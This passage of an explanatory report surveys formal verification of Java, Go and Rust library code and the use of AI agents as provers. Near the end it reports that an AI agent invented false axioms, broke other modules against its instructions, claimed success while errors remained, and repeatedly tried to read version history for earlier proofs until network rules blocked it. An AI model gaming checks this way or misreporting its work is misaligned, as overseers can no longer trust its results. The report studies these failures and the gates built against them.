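When the program subtracts u from v, it replaces C with A + C and D with B + D, which keeps the second equation true. These sums could grow large, so BoringSSL's code checks whether A + C has reached n. If so, it subtracts n from A + C and a from B + D. In the second equation, the first subtraction adds a·n and the other removes it, so they cancel.

Go's code made the two decisions separately. It subtracted n if A + C had reached n, and a if B + D had reached a. Whenever only one of these subtractions happens, nothing cancels it. Arquint gives a = 1 and n = 3 as an input that causes this, and it goes wrong on the very first pass. At the start A = 1 and B = 0, and the rest follows by arithmetic:

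| | v | C | D | D·n − C·a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| After the subtraction, BoringSSL | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| After the subtraction, Go | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The last column should equal v. In Go's version, B + D was 1, which was equal to a, so the program reduced it to 0. A + C was also 1, but it stayed at 1 because it was below n, so invariant (2) no longer held.

Go nevertheless returns the right answer, for this input and for every other with a smaller than n. Arquint's argument runs as follows:

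1. As long as the invariants hold, the two decisions can differ only when A + C is below n and B + D is exactly a.
2. In that case, subtracting invariant (1) from invariant (2) gives v − u = (n − A − C)·a. This is at least a, so v is larger than a.
3. Throughout the loop, a equals some multiple of u plus some multiple of v, neither of them negative. Since v is larger than a, the multiple of v must be zero, and u divides a exactly. By the equation in step 2, u also divides v. So u is already the greatest common divisor.
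4. From here on u never changes. It is odd, so the program does not halve it, and it never exceeds v, so the program does not subtract v from it. The program updates A and B only when it updates u, so they keep their correct values too.

The wrong values of C and D stay in memory until the loop ends, but the program never uses them to compute the result. The code was correct, but nobody had written down why, and the proof cited in its comments did not include the reason.

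Go's version also differs from BoringSSL's in the inputs it accepts. BoringSSL requires a to be smaller than n and checks this when the program runs. One of Go's two functions that use the algorithm has no such requirement, which is natural for a greatest common divisor, but the old proof doesn't cover inputs where a is n or more. Arquint extended the proof to these inputs without changing the code. For them, it guarantees the divisor but not the coefficient A.

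Arquint reported the departures to one of the main maintainers of Go's cryptography code on 5 March 2026, before anyone had proved that the existing code worked. They established that a wrong inverse would at worst cause an availability problem, because later checks in RSA key generation would catch it and return an error instead of a bad key. Arquint later proved that the code computes inverses correctly, provided that 14 small helper functions behave as he specified. Gobra could not check those functions because they work on individual bits.

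The repair uses one condition for both subtractions, as BoringSSL does. It also updates the coefficients in place instead of allocating new memory for them on each pass, which made the function 24% faster on average. Go's developers have accepted the repair for version 1.28. Gobra rechecks the old and new versions in about 34 seconds, and an automatic job runs this check after every change to the code in Arquint's repository. BoringSSL has no equivalent automatic check, because its C code is handwritten and the Rocq proof is about a separate copy of the algorithm.

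The verification took about two person-weeks. LinkedList had taken about seven person-months and IdentityHashMap about five, though the proved part of IdentityHashMap was slightly shorter, at 136 lines against Arquint's 162. Arquint had help from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, which wrote invariants and revised them in response to Gobra's error messages. When the proof kept failing, the agent suggested that the separate subtractions might be the cause. But it initially assumed the code was correct and kept looking for a proof to match. Arquint had to prompt it several times to compare the code with the Rocq proof before it identified where they differed. It then proposed a repair and verified it. The old code was harder to prove, and the agent failed to do so in April 2026, but a newer version succeeded in August. Most of the two weeks went on understanding the code and the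 generated proofs, and tidying the proofs.

### How serious the findings were

Most of the findings fall into three kinds: failures at extreme sizes, false comments, and code that had diverged from a proved original. The doctored map file exposes a different kind of fault, in which Java uses outside data without checking that it satisfies an invariant.

| Code | Kind of finding | What it takes | Worst effect |
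|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedList | Extreme size | 2<sup>31</sup> elements | Exceptions, or wrong answers with no warning |
| BitSet, copying a range | Extreme size | The highest bit on | Missing bits |
| BitSet, creation from an array | Extreme size | More than 2<sup>25</sup> 64-bit words | Wrong length, missing bits |
| IdentityHashMap, older `put` | Extreme size | A full map | Endless loop |
| IdentityHashMap, loading a file | Unchecked outside data | A doctored file | Endless loop |
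| Dual-pivot quicksort | False comment | Equal elements in the array | None |
| Go's extended GCD, coefficients | Drift from a proved original | Small inputs such as 1 and 3 | None |
| Go's extended GCD, inputs | Drift from a proved original | a equal to n or larger | None |

TimSort belongs in two of these groups, because its false invariant mattered only on very large arrays. Tests tend to miss failures at extreme sizes, as they missed the midpoint bug, but these failures also do the least harm, since few programs reach such sizes. False comments and drift are harder to notice by testing because the program's output is correct.

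None of these studies reports an attack, lost data or a bad cryptographic key. The endless loops could make a service stop responding, and the silent wrong answers from LinkedList and BitSet could in principle corrupt a calculation. Still, the studies offer little evidence that proof would expose many critical flaws in mature libraries.

Ordinary use also finds bugs of this sort. By 2022, people had reported 877 bugs in Java's collection classes through the official tracker. Users had also run into BitSet's upper limit. In one OpenJDK report, the method for measuring a BitSet's storage returns a negative number. In another, printing a BitSet crashes when the bit just below the highest is on. Java's developers fixed the crash.

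### Which verifications get published

Researchers did not choose these targets at random, so five findings in five studies, or six in six with TimSort, do not show that every trusted library contains a mistake. In slides titled *Dual Pivot Quicksort*, Schiffl (2016) gives the reasons for picking that routine: the TimSort discovery had inspired the project, many people use the code, and it was both "complex enough" and "simple enough". Researchers seldom choose code that is too tangled to verify, and such code may well contain more bugs.

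Attempts that go badly or find nothing are also less likely to become papers. Some papers don't depend on finding a bug. *Experience Report on Formally Verifying Parts of OpenJDK's API with KeY* (Knüppel, Thüm and colleagues, 2018) describes specifying and verifying some methods of Java's library, as a first step towards a larger study. *Formally Verifying an Efficient Sorter* (Beckert, Sanders and colleagues) presents a complete proof of a very fast sorting routine as an achievement in its own right. But an abandoned proof of a routine with no known bugs gives researchers little to write up, and we can't know how many of those exist. Many of the researchers also have a stake in the tools. Arquint, for example, helps to develop Gobra and says so in the paper.

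The definition of a finding is also loose. The paper's abstract mentions the false comment in quicksort, even though the code was correct. If the comment had been accurate, the same study would have simply confirmed that the code was correct.

For these reasons, the published cases cannot show how often a proof attempt on library code will find a bug. They do show that such bugs exist and that several survived years of heavy use. If dramatic discoveries are the easiest to publish, and the published ones are mostly this mild, a typical attempt on code this old and well used probably finds even milder bugs or none. A much larger campaign to verify Rust's standard library is consistent with this, having found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerability. Results could be quite different for newer code, which has had fewer users to run into its mistakes.

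## Which properties could be proved, and which could not?

The proofs about Java's and Go's libraries each covered a small amount of code in depth. The campaign to verify Rust's standard library, which began in November 2024, aimed for breadth and is the best evidence of what current tools can prove on a large scale. A property is hard to prove if nobody can state it precisely or if too many things affect it. The absence of undefined behaviour is therefore the easiest property to prove. Functional correctness, agreement with a reference and termination are harder, and concurrency, timing and floating-point accuracy are harder still. This order is rough, because even a simple property can take a lot of work to prove if the code is complicated.

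### Absence of undefined behaviour

Rust's compiler rejects most programs that could misuse memory. Some low-level code cannot pass those checks, so programmers may mark it `unsafe` and take responsibility for its safety. Cook and colleagues count roughly 7,500 unsafe functions in the standard library, and another 3,000 safe functions that contain unsafe code. Over the last three years, developers have reported more than 74 bugs that break Rust's safety guarantees.

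The absence of undefined behaviour is easy to check because the same list of forbidden operations applies to every function, so nobody has to write a new specification for each one. Le Blanc and Lam (2025), in *Lessons Learned So Far From a Community Effort*, give this as one reason the campaign concentrated on safety, since there is no consensus on what functional correctness should cover. The campaign publishes tasks, called challenges, with rewards of 5,000 to 25,000 dollars, and 25 of the first 27 required only safety.

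Most of the proofs use harnesses for Kani, the bounded model checker. Le Blanc and Lam give the example of a function `double`, which doubles a 32-bit integer but returns `None` if the input is more than half the maximum. In outline, the harness is:

```
x = any 32-bit integer
assume x > MAX / 2
assert double(x) is None
```

Kani treats `x` as 32 undetermined bits, and its solver searches for a value that satisfies the assumption and violates the assertion. If no such value exists, the assertion holds for all of the roughly one billion inputs the assumption allows.

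Contributors wrote 725 Kani harnesses by hand in sixteen months, but by October 2025 they were adding few new contracts. The campaign then built Autoharness, a tool that creates a symbolic value for each of a function's arguments and calls the function. These harnesses need no assertions of their own because Kani checks its built-in rules anyway. Autoharness skipped 17,207 of the library's 33,955 functions and produced harnesses for the other 16,748. Kani verified 11,970 of these, about 35% of all functions in the library.

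A pass means more for some functions than for others. Most of the verified functions (10,194) are safe functions, though Kani follows their calls into any unsafe code. Only 806 are unsafe, about one in nine of the library's unsafe functions. Of those, 622 passed on every possible input without a contract, which is odd because unsafe functions are supposed to require care from their callers. Cook and colleagues conclude that these functions are either harmless or dangerous in ways Kani does not check, and that people need to review them.

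The strongest results are for the 989 functions that Kani verified against contracts, 694 with handwritten harnesses and 295 with automatic ones. They make up about 3% of the library. Writing contracts is slow, and researchers have started using language models for it. For example, *KaPilot* (2026) presents a system for writing Kani specifications and evaluates it on 124 functions.

Kani also does not detect data races or violations of Rust's aliasing rules, so a function can pass every check and still have undefined behaviour. A data race occurs when one thread writes to memory while another uses it without coordination. The aliasing rules restrict when two references may lead to the same memory, and the compiler relies on them when it optimizes. Kani does not check termination either, or whether unsafe code preserves a type's invariants, for example that a vector is never longer than its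 capacity.

### Why so much of the library resisted

Generic code was the largest obstacle, accounting for 9,635 of the skipped functions. The compiler makes a separate copy of a generic function for each type that a program uses. Kani analyses those copies, so it cannot check the function until someone chooses a type. Checking a few representative types may miss one for which the function fails. Deductive verifiers can verify a generic function once for all types, but they need richer specifications. Another 3,826 functions take arguments, such as raw pointers, for which Kani cannot yet generate symbolic values.

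Of the harnesses that Autoharness produced, 4,778 failed, many because they depend on intrinsics, which are operations whose meaning comes from the compiler or the processor. A verifier has no Rust code to read for these operations, so someone has to write a model of each one, and a wrong model makes the proof wrong. Cook and colleagues list 71 intrinsics that Kani does not support and 813 library functions without models, including 721 for SIMD instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once.

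Other functions have requirements that are awkward to express in a contract. `Rc::from_raw` requires a pointer that came from `Rc::into_raw`, but a pointer's value doesn't show where it came from. Also, merely creating a misaligned reference is undefined behaviour in Rust, so it is too late to check the alignment in a postcondition.

### What the campaign found

The campaign found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerability, but it did find faulty SIMD shift operations, functions missing a necessary `unsafe` marking, incorrect safety comments, and documentation that misdescribed when functions stop with an error. Rust's developers have fixed all of these. Only the SIMD errors produced wrong results, and randomized testing, rather than proof, found them.

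Cook and colleagues take the absence of vulnerabilities as a sign that Rust's existing tests work well, especially those using Miri, an interpreter that checks running programs for undefined behaviour. They see the campaign's main value as the guarantee for each verified function. Le Blanc and Lam, writing about the earlier phase, suggest that confirmation bias may also be a factor, because contributors set out to prove the code correct rather than break it.

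That concern is plausible because of how the campaign sorts its failures. A type may have rules that Kani does not know about, such as the requirement that the nanosecond part of a `Duration` be less than a billion. If Kani generates an invalid value and the function fails, the campaign records "needs contract" rather than a bug. That is usually the right diagnosis, but a real bug could go unnoticed until someone writes the contract. Much of the verified code was also never in serious doubt. Le Blanc and Lam worked on functions that call `transmute`, which reinterprets the bits of one type as another, and judged 67% of the direct callers impossible to misuse. The null result is therefore mainly evidence about the simpler parts of the library.

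### Functional correctness

Sorting is nearly ideal for proving functional correctness because its specification is short: the output must be in order and must be a permutation of the input. This specification was proved for Java's quicksort, and it applies to any sorting routine, however elaborate the code. Beckert and colleagues used KeY to verify a Java version of ips4o, one of the fastest general-purpose sorting algorithms. More elaborate code still needs a longer proof, because each loop and data structure needs its own invariant.

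Some code in Rust's library has a short specification too. Adding an element to the front of a linked list should produce the new element followed by all the old ones. A list can have any length, so simple loop unrolling cannot give a full proof. The proof of Rust's `LinkedList` uses VeriFast, a deductive verifier based on separation logic, which describes memory as pieces that do not overlap. A well-formed list is either empty or a node followed by a well-formed list in separate memory, so no node can appear twice and cycles are impossible. VeriFast verified 19 functions this way, and the safety of five more follows from them. The proof assumes Rust's standard memory allocator, and VeriFast does not yet check all the aliasing rules.

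Programmers can make proofs easier by restricting how they write the code. The sorting library djbsort (2026) builds its sorting programs from minimum and maximum operations, arranged as merges of two sorted lists. For these merges, passing tests on a suitable set of inputs proves that the code works on every input of a given size. The set must be exactly right, and according to the djbsort documentation, one published set was too small because of an off-by-one error.

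### Agreement with a reference

If nobody has written a specification, another program can serve as one. VeriFast requires small changes to Rust's source code, such as replacing one kind of loop with another. A second tool therefore proves that the changed version can do everything the original can, so if the changed version never misuses memory, neither does the original. This proof is manageable because the two versions are nearly identical and can be compared side by side.

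Comparing two programs is harder when they differ more, or when one of them is hardware. For the SIMD challenge, contributors wrote executable models of 565 intrinsics and compared them with the real ones on random inputs, which revealed the wrong shift results. This testing gives high confidence but is not a proof, and agreement with a reference shows that a model is correct only if the reference is correct.

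### Termination

A termination proof needs a quantity that shrinks on every pass and cannot shrink forever, as in binary search. Finding one often depends on an invariant of the whole data structure, such as the requirement that Java's IdentityHashMap always have an empty slot. No method can decide for every program whether it will stop, but most library code stops for a fairly simple reason.

When Kani fully unrolls a loop and confirms that the unrolling limit was high enough, it has also shown that the loop ends. It doesn't show this for loops that it handles with an invariant, because an invariant guarantees only that the state is right after each pass, and a loop that runs forever can satisfy that. Kani's developers plan to add a check that some quantity shrinks on each pass.

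### Concurrency

Threads that run at the same time and share memory can interleave their steps in many orders. Two threads of ten steps each have 184,756. Compilers and processors add more possibilities by reordering memory operations. Under Rust's weakest memory ordering, `Relaxed`, a thread may see another thread's latest write to one variable without seeing that thread's earlier writes to others.

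This subtlety caused a real vulnerability. Rust's `Arc` type lets several threads share a value and counts its owners. Its method `get_mut` lets a caller change the value if no other owners are left. *The Tale of a Bug in Arc* (2018) recounts how researchers on RustBelt, a project to prove Rust's type system and parts of its library sound, discovered that this method did not synchronize enough. It could detect that another thread had given up its share without ensuring that the thread had finished reading the value, so the new write could collide with the old read. Ubuntu's *CVE-2018-25008* (2021) rates the flaw as medium severity (5.9 out of 10) and lists versions of Rust before 1.29.0 as affected.

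An attempt at proof once found a memory-safety vulnerability in concurrent code in Rust's standard library, and the later campaign has barely touched code of that kind. By March 2026, neither of the campaign's two concurrency challenges, one on atomic types and one on `Arc`, had an accepted solution. Kani does not support concurrency. VeriFast does, but its developers have so far applied it only to simplified versions of `Arc` that use the strictest memory ordering.

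The theory is unfinished. *An approach for modularly verifying the core of Rust's atomic reference counting* (Jacobs and Fasse, 2025) proposes a method that covers the core of `Arc` without a memory-ordering assumption that earlier proofs needed. Its soundness argument depends on an open sub-problem under the C20 memory model, which defines the reorderings a program must tolerate, but not under a slightly stricter model.

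Once experts have laid this groundwork, the individual proofs may no longer be the main difficulty. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), researchers deleted the proofs of 217 RustBelt lemmas about types such as `Arc` and `Mutex`, and an AI agent proved them all again, with up to 13 retries for the hardest. But people had already worked out what each lemma should state.

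Automatic tools have the same limit. *RustMC* (2025) describes a model checker for concurrent Rust that detects data races without an added assertion, since they break a built-in rule. It also describes a bug in `rand`, a random-number library, where threads can interfere between two updates that belong together. Each update is legal, so the tool reports the bug only after someone adds an assertion describing the intended result.

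### Timing and floating-point accuracy

Timing can mean how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, which is a mathematical property of the algorithm. *Verified Textbook Algorithms. A Biased Survey* (Nipkow, Eberl and Haslbeck, 2020) covers proofs of this kind of running time as well as proofs of correctness. Timing can also mean how many milliseconds a program takes. That depends on the processor, its caches, the operating system and whatever else is running, none of which the source code describes.

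Floating-point numbers, which computers use for most calculations with fractions, have a limited number of digits, so most operations round their results. In the common 64-bit format, adding 1 to 10<sup>16</sup> gives 10<sup>16</sup>. The order of operations can therefore change the result, and "returns the sum" is false as a specification. A correct specification has to include a limit on the error, and proving it requires tracking the error through every step. Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow (2019) write in *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* that most of the geometry routines in the first release of LEDA, a library of algorithms, were wrong because of rounding.

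Sometimes it is easier to bound the error of a finished answer. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a program that returns 1.58 as the square root of 2.5. The square of 1.58 is 2.4964, which is 0.0036 too small. That shortfall equals the error multiplied by the sum of the true root and 1.58. The true root is at least 1, so the sum is at least 2.58 and the error is below 0.0015, however the program arrived at 1.58.

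### Checking answers instead of programs

Certifying algorithms apply this idea much more widely. An untrusted program returns its answer with a witness, which is extra information that makes the answer easy to check. A small checker then tests the answer and witness against the input. If the checker is correct, every answer it accepts is correct, even if the program has bugs.

LEDA's developers adopted the approach after a bug in their test for whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn without crossing lines. In 1993 a researcher sent them a planar drawing of a graph that the program had classified as non-planar. The program gave users a proof they could check, such as a planar drawing, only when its answer was "planar."

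Matching is a good example. Suppose seven people want to work in pairs, but each will work only with certain others. The program has to form as many pairs as possible.

| Person | Willing to work with | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 2 |
| B | A, C | 2 |
| C | A, B | 2 |
| D | A, E, F, G | 1 |
| E, F and G | D | 0 |

The program answers with the pairs A–B and D–E, which leaves three people without a partner. To show that nobody can do better, it also returns the labels in the last column. The checker has to confirm four things:

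1. Both people in each pair are willing to work together.
2. Nobody is in two pairs.
3. Any two people who are willing to work together either include someone labelled 1 or share the same label of 2 or more.
4. The number of pairs equals the number of people labelled 1, plus half the size of each group with a higher label, rounded down.

By the third condition, every pair includes either someone labelled 1 or two people from one of the other groups. Only D is labelled 1, so at most one pair can be of the first kind. The group labelled 2 has three members, so at most one pair can come from it. The maximum is therefore two pairs, which is how many the answer has. Proving that suitable labels always exist is difficult, but users do not need that proof to trust this answer.

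LEDA's matching program has 280 lines, and its checker has 26. The developers thought the checker was so simple that it was obviously correct. When researchers tried to verify it, they noticed that it never tested whether the pairs in the answer belonged to the graph, which is the first condition above. The code that Abdulaziz and colleagues print does not test the second condition either, so it would accept D–E together with D–F. The researchers then verified a hand translation of the checker, and estimated that verifying the full matching program would take several person-years.

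The extended GCD algorithm from Go's library also produces a witness, the coefficients A and B. If a number divides both inputs, a and n, and equals A·a − B·n, it must be their greatest common divisor. Checking both conditions takes only a few multiplications and divisions, without any loop invariants.

### When checking helps

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. SAT solvers, which Kani relies on, determine whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. If one does, the solver returns it. Showing that none does requires a proof, which can be exponentially long, although each step is easy to check. Even so, the annual SAT competition has required such proofs in its main tracks for several years, according to *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025). *PBLean* (2026) lists formally verified checkers for such proofs in several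 proof assistants.

Some results can be checked without a witness. To test whether C is the product of two large matrices A and B, a checker can choose a random vector x and compare A(Bx) with Cx, which takes far less work than multiplying the matrices again. McConnell and colleagues show that, for matrices of zeros and ones with arithmetic modulo 2, each trial catches a wrong product with a probability of at least one half. With twenty independent trials, the chance of missing it is less than one in a million. Rounding complicates the comparison for floating-point matrices, because A(Bx) and Cx may differ slightly even when C is correct.

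In other cases a useful witness does not exist or costs too much:

- **Binary search:** two neighbouring elements, one smaller than the key and one larger, show that the key is absent, but only if the array is sorted. Checking that takes much longer than the search.
- **Randomized algorithms that may return a wrong answer:** with a fast and certain check, a program could simply repeat the algorithm until the answer was right. Many such algorithms have no known version that is both as fast and never wrong.
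- **Running an arbitrary program:** given a program that is supposed to stop, no algorithm can always return either its output or a proof that the promise was false. That would solve the halting problem.

McConnell and colleagues prove that every deterministic program has a witness of a kind, consisting of the program's text, a proof of its correctness and a record of its run. Because this witness includes the correctness proof, it is little help to anyone who turned to witnesses because that proof was too hard.

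A witness can also only show that the answer is correct. A program could return a perfect matching while deleting a file. Checkers therefore work well for code that only has to compute an answer, but are much less useful for code that must not leak data or act without permission.

The untrusted program can also be an AI system. *RPX* (2026) describes certificates that let a checker confirm how a mathematical optimization model rewritten by AI agents relates to the original. Nobody has yet verified that checker. It uses exact arithmetic, so its conclusions can differ from those of a floating-point solver in borderline cases.

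### Properties without a formal statement

The RPX certificates do not show that the optimization model matches the original plain-language request. No proof could show this directly, because a proof can start only after someone has translated the request into a mathematical statement.

Other properties lack a formal statement because nobody has settled on one. Rust, for example, has no official formal definition, and there are competing proposals for its aliasing rules. A later decision could invalidate proofs that are sound today, but the language's developers can solve that problem by choosing a definition.

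It is much less clear what would show that a requirement such as "the training data contains nothing harmful" or "the log records everything important" is met. Developers can prove a more precise substitute, for example that the log records every file an agent changes, but people still have to judge whether the substitute is good enough. Researchers do know how to state isolation formally, as the requirement that one program cannot read another's data.

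| Property | Example | Tool | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No undefined behaviour | 11,970 functions in Rust's library, for the kinds Kani checks | Kani | Generic code, missing models of intrinsics |
| Functional correctness | Sorting with ips4o | KeY | An invariant for every loop and data structure |
| Agreement with a reference | Original and annotated versions of Rust's `LinkedList` | VeriFast's refinement checker | Programs that work in different ways |
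| Termination | Java's TimSort | KeY | Finding a quantity that always shrinks |
| No data races | `Arc` | RustBelt's proofs in Rocq | Reordered memory operations |
| Running time | Textbook algorithms | Proof assistants | Step counts do not give real time |
| Floating-point accuracy | Square root of 2.5 | A bound on the finished answer | Rounding at every step |
| Correctness of one answer | Matching | A small proved checker | Some problems have no useful witness |
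| Faithfulness to a plain-language request | Optimization models written by AI agents | None | No formal statement to prove |

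## What did the proofs cost, and what have AI provers changed?

Developers leave most software unproved largely because proofs have been so expensive. The usual example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), its proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. In 2026, AI systems wrote proofs many times longer than seL4's, and one verified a widely used cryptographic library for less than $500 in model fees. Most of the saving is in writing the proofs, but people still have to do a lot of work to decide what to prove.

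### Where the human effort went

Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes that the proofs of CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq, are eight times as long as the compiler itself. Deductive verifiers need much less text because a solver works out most of the steps. For TimSort, the specification was about as long as the code. But verification with these tools can still be slow. The IdentityHashMap proof took about five person-months for 136 lines of Java, or 27 lines a month, compared with 36 for seL4. The comparison is crude, but it suggests that much of the effort goes into work other than the steps a solver can automate.

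Before writing the proof steps, people have to write the specification, often more than once, as the LinkedList team did. They also have to find the invariants. Dafny describes this as a barrier to adoption, since it takes a knowledge of logic that most developers have never needed.

When the code later changes, someone has to repair the proof. Effort figures tend to leave this work out because it happens after the paper is published. If a function's contract changes along with its code, the proof of every function that calls it may fail too. A project can avoid these repairs by proving a separate copy of the algorithm, as BoringSSL's developers did, but then nothing ensures that the proof still matches the code. The drift in Go's extended GCD went unnoticed for this reason.

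### From a fuzz test to a theorem

The largest AI result of 2026 avoided most of the specification work by reusing tests. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a collaboration with the formal methods company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All were already in OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software. The theorems cover 239 fuzz-test entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

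A fuzz test is a short program that passes arbitrary bytes to a library. For a library that reads XML documents, it might look like this in outline:

```
input = any sequence of bytes
document = parse(input)
free(document)
```

The test contains no right answer to compare the result with, so a fuzzer can only look for crashes. To turn the same test into a theorem, the generated inputs have to become all inputs:

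1. Compile the test and the library into one binary for RISC-V, a processor instruction set that is relatively simple to model.
2. Describe in Rocq how each instruction changes the processor's registers and memory, and how Linux responds when the program asks it for something.
3. State that for every input under 64 MB, the program in this model exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.
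4. Have Claude write a proof, which Rocq's kernel accepts or rejects.

The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try more than a tiny fraction of them. The theorem also covers any assertion in the test, such as that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original.

Kani's automatic harnesses for Rust use a similar idea, but unrolling a loop that reads millions of bytes would be impractical. A proof in Rocq can use a loop invariant instead.

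Verifying the compiled binary also removes the compiler from the trusted computing base, because the proof covers the instructions the compiler produced. But such proofs are very long. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports a total of 180 million lines. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian software news site OpenNET, gives about 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction.

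The length of a proof used to be a fair guide to the labour it took, but it no longer is. At seL4's pace of 10,000 lines per person-year, 180 million lines would take 18,000 person-years, but that is not a sensible estimate of the labour saved, because people would have written shorter proofs or, more likely, none at all.

### What the no-crash proofs found and left out

OpenNET reports that while building the proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that heavy fuzzing had missed. They include logic errors as well as vulnerabilities, among them a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML library written in C. The earlier proof efforts on Java, Go and Rust found far fewer bugs. The language probably explains part of the difference, because C compilers accept many of the memory errors that Rust's compiler rejects. The result also weakens the suspicion that proof attempts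 on mature code would usually find very little.

Still, "does not crash" is a weak property. A parser that returned an empty document for every input would satisfy it. For most programs, the 64 MB input limit also excludes the kind of failure that made verification of library code famous. Even at one byte per element, the arrays known to trigger the midpoint bug or crash Java's 2013 TimSort would not fit in an input under that limit, though a program that expands its input, such as a decompressor, could still reach those sizes.

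Claude also proved two stronger results. The first is that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to the published standard. For the second, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language in Rust and used Verus to prove that it follows a formal account of how Python programs should behave. To check that account, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences in the remaining programs, roughly 850, were known edge cases. The evidence that the formal account matches the Python people use therefore comes from testing rather than from the proof.

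The model of the machine also leaves out threads, dynamic linking (loading shared libraries when the program starts) and faulty hardware, according to OpenNET. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, the usual Linux C library, while the proofs are about RISC-V binaries with a simpler library, musl. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic acknowledging this difference. An overflow that Claude found in the RISC-V version is usually a mistake in the source code and so affects every processor, but a proof about one binary does not apply to a different one.

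Leip reports that `strcmp`, a function that compares two pieces of text, compiles to 14 instructions in musl on RISC-V. The version that glibc selects for the x86 processor in Leip's project has 316, with 45 jumps. A plain C program on x86 with glibc also tends to execute about ten times as many distinct instructions before its own code begins as one on RISC-V with musl.

Leip's project, a collaboration between the security companies Zellic and V12, began in mid-September 2026. By the end of October it had produced a proof covering every run of one x86 program with glibc, from launch to exit. The theorem assumes one particular processor, a kernel that never refuses a request for memory, and no interference from outside. It allows the program to crash during start-up but limits what the program may do in that case. The work does not yet cover threads or dynamic linking. Six weeks is still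 quick for a problem the RISC-V study had left open.

### A cryptographic library for 467 dollars

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to prove the full functional correctness of a single library, curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for elliptic-curve cryptography that the messaging app Signal uses. Three people had already verified it with Verus in what they described as a focused five-month effort. CryptoProver, the paper's system for directing the general-purpose coding agent Claude Code, produced a new proof in 11.4 hours, at a recorded cost of $466.99, without changing any executable code.

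People specified the contracts of the library's public functions and provided a trusted set of definitions, arithmetic facts and axioms (statements the proof may use without proving them). The agent had to supply the rest of the proof. For a function that compresses a point on the curve into a string of bytes, for example, it received the code and the public contract, and had to state what each stretch of arithmetic achieves and then prove it. This includes much of the work of finding invariants, which people using solvers have mostly had to do themselves.

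The agent wrote specifications only for intermediate steps, and one that was too weak, and so too easy to prove, would have left the proof of the public contract unfinished. A false specification would also be caught, provided that the agent had to prove it. The agent did write a false one during the run, and corrected it after a machine-checked counterexample.

The final proof used 48 axioms, all already in the trusted library. It had 48.5% as many lines as the human proof, so AI proofs are not always long. The enormous proofs about binaries therefore probably reflect the level of detail in machine code. More than half of the proof functions in the AI version had no counterpart in the human one.

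Other runs on the same library went less well:

| Run | Time | Model fees | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of the system, with intermediate specifications supplied | 52.2 hours | $1,452 | Reported 97.1% success; 16 faulty proofs |
| Claude Fable 5 without CryptoProver | 7.4 hours | $1,117 | Reported success; 7 errors left |
| CryptoProver with Claude Fable 5 | 11.4 hours | $467 | Complete |
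| CryptoProver with Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.3 hours | $857 | Complete |

In the early version, 11 of the faulty proofs relied on axioms the agent had invented, and 10 of those axioms were false. One of them stated that any bytes are the compressed form of any point. The other five proofs worked on their own but broke proofs elsewhere in the library.

The prompt had told the agent not to add axioms, break other modules or change the specification, but the system automatically checked only the last of these rules. That rule held through all 451 rounds, while the agent violated the other two. Sun and colleagues conclude that "rules without gates are only suggestions", a gate being a check that the system itself runs. The finished system has eight gates, including one that rejects any new axiom, one that rechecks every file the agent edited, and one that rejects attempts to read source code from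 the project's version history, which might contain an earlier proof. The agent working without CryptoProver tried 38 times to look through that history, and the researchers' network restrictions blocked every attempt.

The researchers traced the invented axioms to very long sessions, in which the agent kept rereading its own earlier work and its performance declined. Lack of ability does not seem to have been the cause, because the same model found and proved correct versions of all 11 properties in a fresh session for $45.

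This episode complicates Kleppmann's argument that hallucinations in AI-written proofs do not matter because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof. A proof that follows correctly from a false axiom is still valid, so the checker accepts it. An agent that can edit the axioms or the specification can therefore pass the check without proving the intended property. The gates block the ways of doing this that the researchers know about, but the researchers say there may be others.

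The contrast between five months and 11.4 hours also exaggerates the saving, as the researchers acknowledge. Five months is a calendar period, and nobody recorded the hours worked. The 11.4 hours began after people had supplied the contracts and the trusted library, divided the work into ordered targets and built the system. They had also tuned the system's prompts and gates on this same library, which they chose partly because it had a human proof for comparison. Each row of the table is also a single run or campaign, not an average.

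A second library gives some evidence that the method works on other code. The researchers wrote a formal version of the published standard for ChaCha20, an encryption algorithm, and had it independently validated. CryptoProver then verified an existing Rust implementation in 15 minutes for $4.14. This job was much smaller, with 13 verified items compared with more than 2,000 for the first library, and it left out the versions that use SIMD instructions. For both libraries, the proofs show only that the code computes correct results, so an attacker who can measure how long it takes to run might still learn something about the key.

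### What people still write and review

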